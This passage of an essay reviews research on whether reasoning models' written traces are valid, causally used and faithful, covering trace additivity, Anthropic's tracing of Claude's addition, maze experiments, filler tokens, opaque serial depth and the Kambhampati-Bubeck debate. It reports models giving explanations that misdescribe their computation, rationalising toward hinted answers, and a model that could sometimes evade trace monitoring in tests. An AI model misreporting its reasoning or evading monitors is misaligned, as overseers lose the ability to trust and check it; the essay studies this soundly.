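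This limits the original finding more than it contradicts it. No calculation or chain of inferences leads from "alcolismo" to "mavinchi", and people often disagreed about the answer. The models' choices matched people's only about half the time when both options were invented words. If more thought doesn't help with a problem, there is little reason to expect two systems to think longer about the same items.

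### Two questions at once

The studies described so far compare trace length with something outside the model. Another test is whether trace lengths behave like amounts of work. If they do, a question that takes 1,000 tokens and an unrelated one that takes 2,000 should take about 3,000 when answered together. Zhang, Sun and colleagues call this property compositionality in *When Reasoning Meets Its Laws* (2025).

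They define a question's complexity κ(x) as the smallest number of basic steps that solves it, and its cost C(x) as the average number of tokens in the model's trace. Two questions are independent if the complexity of the pair is the sum of their separate complexities. An ideal reasoner's cost, they propose, should be proportional to complexity, apart from a small overhead, so for independent questions

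C(x₁ and x₂) ≈ C(x₁) + C(x₂).

Nobody can calculate the smallest number of steps for an ordinary mathematics question. Zhang and colleagues therefore treated questions as independent if they came from different subjects, such as algebra and geometry. They made 250 pairs from a standard set of problems, and ten models answered each question alone and each pair together, eight times each. To calculate the score, they added up the differences, in either direction, between the tokens used for each pair and the sum for its two questions answered alone, then divided by the total of those sums. For example, if two questions take 3,000 tokens in total when answered alone and 2,000 or 4,000 when answered together, the difference is a third.

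The scores ranged from 0.32 to 0.53, so the typical departure was about a third to a half of the expected length. Some of this must be noise. If the lengths of a model's traces for the same question varied by about 40%, averages of eight would give a score somewhat over 0.1 even for a perfectly additive model. The tested models seem to depart from additivity by more than that, but the score ignores direction, so it doesn't show whether the traces for pairs were longer or shorter than the sum.

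The models did much better on a simpler test. Zhang and colleagues wrote 40 questions that each repeat an operation up to 30 times, and checked whether traces get longer as the repetitions increase. Averaged over the questions, the rank correlation between repetitions and trace length was at least 0.967 for nine of the ten models and 0.875 for the smallest. The models generally write more when there is more to do, but the length of a trace for combined questions doesn't match the sum of the lengths for each question alone.

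Adding up would be informative only when combined with other evidence, as three imaginary models show. The first question needs three steps and the second needs seven.

| Rule for the length of the trace | First question | Second question | Sum | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens per step | 300 | 700 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 500 tokens per question, whatever it is | 500 | 500 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
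| 200 tokens to begin, then 100 per step | 500 | 900 | 1,400 | 1,200 |

The second model is perfectly additive, although its traces are unrelated to difficulty. The third works through every step but fails the test because it writes one introduction for the pair but two for the separate questions. Zhang and colleagues assume such overheads are small, which is more plausible for long traces than for short ones. A model might also check both answers at once, or reach the 20,480-token limit more often on pairs.

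Additivity can also come directly from training on length. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned four models on correct traces chosen because the lengths for the two questions nearly added up to the length for the pair. The smallest model's score improved from 0.53 to 0.31 (lower is better). Its average accuracy on six sets of problems rose from 47.6% to 52.4%, compared with 49.3% after training on correct traces chosen at random. A model may therefore have additive traces because its developers selected for them, in which case the additivity is not independent evidence of how it solves problems.

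If a model's traces were additive without such training, and also grew with the number of steps, token counts would be a reasonable measure of how much work the model writes out, but they wouldn't show how it organizes that work. A model that finishes one question before starting the other could write as many tokens as a model that switches between them, much as a serial search and a parallel search with shared capacity take the same time. The order of the text would distinguish the two models if each works on a question while writing about it.

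## Written reasoning as a record of computation

A model can write a correct proof of an answer that it reached in some other way. A reader can confirm the answer by checking that each line of the proof follows. To learn how the model reached it, the reader also has to find out whether the answer depends on the proof and whether the proof describes what the model did.

In the A-to-F problem, a model might write "A gives B, B gives C, C gives D" and then answer that D follows from A. The steps are valid if each one follows from the premises. Anyone with the list of rules can check this. The answer depends on the steps if changing them would change it. We can test this by editing the trace and letting the model continue. The steps match the computation if the model derived B, then C, then D on the way to its answer. This match is called trace faithfulness, and testing it usually requires evidence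 from inside the network.

A trace can have any one of these properties without the other two, as the last three of these imaginary models show:

| How the model works | Steps are valid | Answer depends on steps | Steps report the computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies a rule to the last letter it wrote, writes the result and continues | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Settles the answer in its layers by searching back from D, then writes the chain from A | Yes | No | No |
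| Guesses yes because the list has many rules, then writes "there are many rules, so yes" | No | No | Yes |
| Writes F whenever it has derived C, and treats that F as C when it reads it back | No | Yes | No |

The first model resembles the two-layer transformer that writes out implication chains. Its trace is part of the computation because each letter it writes is the input to the next step.

### How Claude adds 36 and 59

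Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes what researchers found when Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024, added 36 and 59. In the full study, published in the company's Transformer Circuits Thread, the researchers broke the model's internal states into features, patterns of activity that respond to a recognizable property of the input, such as a number ending in 9. They then traced which features contributed to which others. They also ran the model on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 to see what the arithmetic features respond to.

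The model uses two paths at once. One path estimates the size of the sum. Features for numbers of roughly the right size activate a feature for "something near 36 plus something near 60", which activates one for "the sum is near 92". The other path finds the last digit. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a feature that works like an entry in a memorized addition table, and that feature activates one for "the sum ends in 5". The model answers 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92. If the paths combine in this way, the answer is right whenever the estimate is less than five away from the true sum, because only one in every ten numbers has the right last digit.

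When the researchers asked how it got 95, the model wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. The arithmetic is correct, but carrying is a serial method, in which the ones must be added before the tens. When the researchers traced how the model produced the 95 in this longer exchange, they found the same parallel paths as before. The two methods are weakly equivalent because they give the same sums, but the model described the one it had not used.

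The account is therefore valid but does not describe the computation. The model wrote the answer first, so the answer could not have depended on the account. A reasoning trace comes before the answer and can influence it, so this example is weaker evidence about traces than it may seem.

The researchers also tested the addition-table feature by intervening on it. In a list of academic references, the same feature helps the model predict the year in which volume 36 of a journal appeared, by adding 36 to 1959. When they replaced the feature for "6 plus 9" with the one for "9 plus 9", the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, so the feature does control the last digit. The swap doesn't rule out carrying, because both sums carry a 1. A better test would swap in the feature for a pair that carries nothing, such as "0 plus 1". If the model carries, its answer to 36 + 59 should become 81, because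 the tens would be 3 + 5 with nothing added. If it estimates the size separately, the answer should become 91.

Such a test would be useful because Anthropic says its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts. Anthropic's explanation for the mismatch is still plausible. The model learns to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations people wrote, but those explanations don't show it how to add within its layers, so it develops its own method.

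The same research also looked at traces that came before the answer. On a problem that needed the square root of 0.64, the trace was faithful, because features for the intermediate step, the square root of 64, were active inside the model. When a problem needed the cosine of a large number, the model sometimes wrote that it had done a calculation, but the researchers could find no sign of it. When they gave the model a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards to find steps that would lead there. The transformer that finds paths through trees also works backwards from its goal, then writes the path from start to goal. Working backwards is sound in that task because the path it finds is still valid, but with a wrong hint it produces an argument for a wrong answer.

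### Training on the wrong traces

Natural language is too loose for anyone to check every step of a long trace automatically. In *Beyond Semantics* (2025), Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues in Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University avoided this problem by training small transformers on mazes. They trained a network with about 380 million parameters on 500,000 mazes, each on a 30-by-30 grid. Each maze came with a path from start to goal and a record of how the search algorithm A* found it.

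A* keeps a list of cells it could explore next. For each one, it adds the distance travelled so far to an estimate of the distance left, then explores the cell with the lowest total. The trace records every cell that A* adds to the list and every cell it explores. A program can therefore check whether A* could have taken each step in a model's trace.

The researchers then trained other models on the same mazes and paths, but paired each maze with the trace of a search through a different maze. In the table, a path counts as correct if it is legal and reaches the goal, even if it isn't the shortest.

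| Mazes in training | Traces in training | Correct paths, same kind of maze | Correct paths, unfamiliar caves | Correct paths with a valid trace, same kind of maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without loops | None | 10.0% | 0.1% | – |
| Without loops | Matching | 79.9% | 0.0% | 97.7% |
| Without loops | Swapped | 83.3% | 11.7% | 0% |
| With loops | Matching | 56.2% | 62.1% | 81.1% |
| With loops | Swapped | 89.1% | 95.4% | 0% |

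Models trained on irrelevant traces did at least as well in these tests as models trained on the correct ones, and far better than a model trained without traces, even though the traces they wrote were never valid for the maze they were given. This is strong evidence that a model can benefit from learning to write a trace even if the trace is invalid as an account of the problem.

It provides less evidence about the other two properties. Valmeekam and colleagues changed the traces in the training data, not the traces a finished model was using, so the results don't show whether the models trained on matching traces depended on them. Those matching traces might still report a search of the right maze, which swapped traces can't do.

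Even the models with matching traces sometimes gave a correct path after an invalid trace. Valmeekam and colleagues argue that if valid traces reliably predicted correct answers, 100% of correct answers would have valid traces. This is a harsh standard, since a single wrong operation invalidates a trace of several thousand tokens, and the observed 97.7% comes close to meeting it. The gap was much larger on hard problems. A model trained on traces of 1,000 to 3,500 tokens solved only 16.2% of mazes that needed 4,000 to 4,500 tokens, and about half of its correct paths for those mazes came with invalid traces.

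Accuracy fell when only some of the training traces were swapped, and recovered when nearly all were. The researchers suggest that consistent traces help models more than meaningful ones do. Alternatively, models may learn to ignore the content of their traces if it is always irrelevant, but learn from a mixture to rely on content that is often wrong.

They also trained the models further with reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct paths whatever the trace contained. The accuracy of the model trained on looped mazes with matching traces rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, while the share of its correct paths with valid traces fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. In the model trained on mazes without loops, validity stayed at 97% to 98%. So rewarding only answers can make traces less valid, but doesn't always. Developers train large reasoning models in a similar way, but first train them on a great deal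 of human text, which may keep their traces closer to ordinary reasoning.

### Dots, deleted steps and an empty thinking block

Other experiments test more directly whether answers depend on the trace. According to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, researchers at New York University found in 2024 that strings of dots, called filler tokens, could work in place of a readable chain of thought. The dots record no intermediate results, but the model runs all its layers at each one, so it can do more calculations in parallel. An answer can therefore depend on the presence of a trace without depending on its content. The result is old for this field, and it doesn't show how current models use meaningful tokens, only that a transformer can make use of meaningless ones.

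In 2025, researchers at Northeastern University and the University of California, Berkeley, tested whether models' answers depend on the content of their written reasoning. According to Quanta Magazine, they found that 30% to 60% of the steps in the traces of open reasoning models had "minimal causal impact" on the answers to mathematics problems, and that removing half of the steps hardly reduced accuracy. The figure could overstate how many steps have little effect. If a model derives C twice, deleting one derivation may not change the answer, although deleting both would. The result also implies that the other 40% to 70% of steps had some effect. A step can affect the answer and still misrepresent the computation, like the F that stands for C in the table of imaginary models.

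A cruder test is to skip the trace. Ma, He and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking*, did this with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, an open model trained on the traces of the larger DeepSeek-R1. They filled the thinking section of its output with one sentence, worded as if the model were saying it had finished thinking, and let it continue from there.

Without its thinking section, the model did about as well as usual on two sets of theorem-proving problems while writing less than a third as many tokens. On most other problems it did worse with a single attempt, but it caught up when one success in several attempts counted as solving the problem. With a limit of 700 tokens, it scored 51.3% on a set of competition problems without the thinking section and 28.9% with it. Such a low limit favours skipping the thinking section, because a model that reaches the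 limit while still thinking has to answer at once. With about 3,500 tokens, thinking gave better results on a single attempt.

The experiment shows that many answers don't depend on the thinking section. They may still depend on written reasoning, because the model wrote out a step-by-step solution before its final answer. It mostly skipped the searching, checking and backtracking that usually come first. Both this experiment and the removal of steps test whether answers depend on the written reasoning, but not whether the steps are valid or describe the computation.

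Which tokens researchers remove also matters. In *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025), researchers deleted every token except numbers and symbols from traces for multiplication and similar problems. Only the intermediate results remained, but accuracy changed little. The researchers concluded that the main function of a trace is to store those results. If that is right, a model could do without half the words in a trace and still depend heavily on the rest.

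### When a model has to write things down

The transformer architecture gives good reason to expect models to depend on their traces for hard problems. Information moves from earlier layers to later ones, and a result from a late layer can reach an early layer only if the model writes a token, which then passes through all the layers with the rest of the text. If a calculation has more consecutive steps than the layers can carry out, the model has to use the trace as working memory.

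Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) make this argument quantitative in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*. They treat a network as a circuit of simple operations, whose depth is the number of operations on its longest path. Adding four numbers has a depth of two, because the circuit can add two pairs at the same time and then add the results. They define a network's depth as that of the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that computes the same function. Without the size limit, a huge table of answers would make every function shallow. Opaque serial depth is the greatest depth between one point that people can read and the next. In an ordinary transformer, these points are its tokens.

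Finding the shallowest circuit is usually impractical, so the researchers calculated upper limits. For Google's Gemma 3 27B, the limit is

11,322 + 20 log₂ T,

where T is the number of tokens in the text. At the model's maximum length of 131,072 tokens, this comes to 11,662. Doubling the length of the text adds only 20, while every token the model writes allows another pass through the whole network. A trace of 1,000 tokens therefore allows a calculation about 1,000 times as deep.

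These limits are far higher than the number of reasoning steps a model can take in its layers, because even a simple comparison uses many elementary operations. The number of steps in a written proof isn't a reliable guide either, because a network that merges short chains into longer ones can double the distance it covers with each layer, as the work on implication chains showed. The argument applies most strongly to problems with no such shortcut. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that complexity theorists suspect these include some kinds of planning under uncertainty.

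To find out when a model needs a written trace, researchers have to test models that can't write one. In a simple case, Claude 3.5 Haiku answered a question about the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Anthropic found that features for Texas were active inside the model before it answered "Austin". When the researchers swapped these for features of California, the answer changed to "Sacramento", which shows that the model had used the state as an intermediate step without writing it down.

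*The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, 2026) measured how many such steps models can manage. Each problem required finding a path through a graph, and a model had to plan a set number of steps before it wrote anything. Training used only the final answers, so the models had to discover a method themselves. Tiny transformers trained from scratch managed up to three steps, and fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B managed five. GPT-5.4 managed seven with a few solved examples in its prompt. A method discovered on problems of up to five steps also worked on new problems of up to eight.

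GPT-5.4 seems to need a trace on this kind of problem from about eight steps, though this figure is based only on its answers, and newer models may do better. A model that merged pieces of the path could plan seven steps in three rounds, so the number of steps planned may overstate the number of consecutive operations performed. The limit also depends on training. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey, concludes that the number of layers strictly limits how many steps a model can take without writing. But *Can Latent Reasoning Drive LLM Outputs Without a Trace?* (2026) suggests that the shallow depths measured so far reflect how developers trained the models, because a change in training let models take at least five times as many steps.

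An observer who argues that a model must have used its written reasoning needs to know what that model can do without it. The argument fails for 36 + 59, which Claude can add in its layers. It also fails, even on a hard problem, if the model has memorized the answer or found it in a hint. It is much more convincing for a long calculation that the model has never seen.

Where the argument works, it shows that the answer depends on the trace, but not that the steps are valid or that the model uses the tokens according to their English meaning. *State over Tokens* (2025) distinguishes reasoning tokens, which carry the state of a computation from one step to the next, from reasoning text, which is the same tokens as a person reads them in English. The English reading probably matches the tokens' role in the computation most of the time, because models learn to write from human text. Brown-Cohen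 and colleagues give this as a reason to treat tokens as readable, but add that the reason would weaken if developers greatly increased training that rewards a trace only for being useful.

There is also some evidence that models work out much of a trace as they write it, rather than finishing the whole calculation internally first. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) reports using a probe to predict the next eight tokens of a trace from the model's internal state. For the next two tokens, the correct token was among the top five guesses more than half the time. Accuracy generally fell for later tokens, except on tasks whose traces follow a regular pattern. However, a probe can miss information that the internal state contains.

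A faithful trace can still omit the computation within each step. Suppose a model working on a longer problem writes "36 + 59 = 95" and uses the 95 in its next line. The trace may correctly record that the model computed the sum at that point and needed the result, but it leaves out the two parallel paths that produced the sum. In Pylyshyn's terms, the written steps could match the model's procedure if we treat addition as a basic operation. A valid proof can therefore show, line by line, how a model reached its answer if editing a line changes the answer in the expected way and the model could not have reached the answer without writing. Explaining the computation within a line requires studying the model's layers.

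### Kambhampati and Bubeck

In *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) think that even this gives the text too much credit. They accept that writing intermediate tokens improves a model's answers, but they object to treating the tokens as a readable, trustworthy account of how the model reached its answer. Some passages may look like human reasoning, but they think the resemblance could be accidental and could disappear with more training that rewards only answers. Their criticism does not extend to research into how the tokens help the model itself.

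Their alternative, which they call speculative, is that a trace works as an addition to the prompt. For a task T, there may be some extra text PA that makes the model more likely to solve it:

P(the model solves T, given T + PA) > P(the model solves T, given T alone).

On this view, reasoning models have learned to produce a prompt augmentation that helps with each task, whether or not the text makes sense to a reader. Kambhampati told Quanta Magazine that producing this text is like mumbling to yourself to jog your memory. He thinks that models retrieve approximate matches from what they learned in training, and that describing a solution step by step should be harder for them than guessing it.

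Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at OpenAI, takes nearly the opposite view. He told Quanta Magazine that the whole point is that "the model is reasoning like a human would". His main evidence is what the models achieve. In May 2026, for example, an OpenAI model solved the unit distance problem, a famous open problem in mathematics. He dismissed earlier experiments by Apple researchers, in which reasoning models failed on puzzles, saying the failures came from a training quirk in models that are now obsolete. He would rather discuss what models can do than whether they do it for the right reasons.

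Bubeck has a point about the age and size of the models. The maze experiments used a network that is tiny by current standards, and every researcher who spoke to Quanta accepted that results from small open models may not carry over to the best commercial ones. However, a model's success is weak evidence about its trace, because a correct proof can follow a trace with any combination of the three properties. For the unit distance proof, OpenAI released a summary that two human experts had rewritten with the help of another OpenAI model, according to Quanta, although Bubeck said the company had released the chain of thought. Mathematicians can check the argument from the summary, but nobody outside the company can use it to determine whether the original trace was valid or whether the answer depended on it.

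Kambhampati is right that a trace should not make people trust an answer they can't check. In a study by his group, people who saw a trace or a summary of one were more likely to accept wrong answers than people who saw only the answer. His claim that guessing should be easier than writing out the steps is less convincing. Small transformers learned implication problems when they wrote out the steps but not when they had to answer yes or no immediately, so for problems of that kind, writing out the steps is easier to learn.

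The idea that the trace is an addition to the prompt also fits the view he opposes better than he suggests. A written intermediate result is extra text that makes the right answer more likely because of its content. To distinguish the two views, researchers would have to replace a result in the trace with a different one that looks equally natural. If the text only helps the model retrieve something similar from training, the answer should often stay the same. If the model uses the result, the answer should change to the one that follows from the new value.

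### What developers say about their models' traces

Developers read traces, often with the help of another model, for signs that a system is doing something it shouldn't. They don't need the trace to explain every step. A trace that misdescribes how the system did its arithmetic can still be useful for this, as long as it mentions what the system plans to do.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, published with the model on 3 September, reports that Astra's traces are harder to monitor than those of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and that the model could sometimes evade monitoring in tests that pushed it to do so. The company says that it will keep working to preserve monitoring, but also that these results show the importance of auditing techniques that go beyond the trace. This position is fairly cautious for the developer of a reasoning model, and it contrasts with Bubeck's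 confidence that the trace shows human-like reasoning.

Astra's design may also affect how much the model has to write down. Kahn (2026) reports in *Fortune* that part of the network uses recurrent depth, in which tokens pass through the same block of layers several times before the model writes anything. If a block of ten layers runs four times, for example, the model can take as many consecutive steps as it could with forty layers. It would then need a written trace only for harder problems. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and other researchers at the company replied that they had limited the technique so that the model's reasoning stays legible. Pachocki expects that monitoring could become harder for reasons unrelated to the architecture.

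Until recently, this kind of depth had grown only gradually, as Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) found in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*. They estimated how much consecutive computation open-weight models can do between readable points, and found that it mostly follows the number of layers. They want developers to report the figure for each model. It would help outsiders judge when a model could have reached an answer without a written trace, though it would not show whether a trace is faithful.

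The other way to go beyond the trace is to look for internal states that a model can put into words. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026), a study of filler tokens, cites a paper titled *Verbalizable representations form a global workspace in language models*. In psychology, a global workspace is a shared store whose contents are available to many mental processes at once. If language models have something similar, they should report states inside it more reliably than states outside it. The addition features in Claude 3.5 Haiku would be a natural test, since they determine the answer but are missing from the model's explanation of how it got there.
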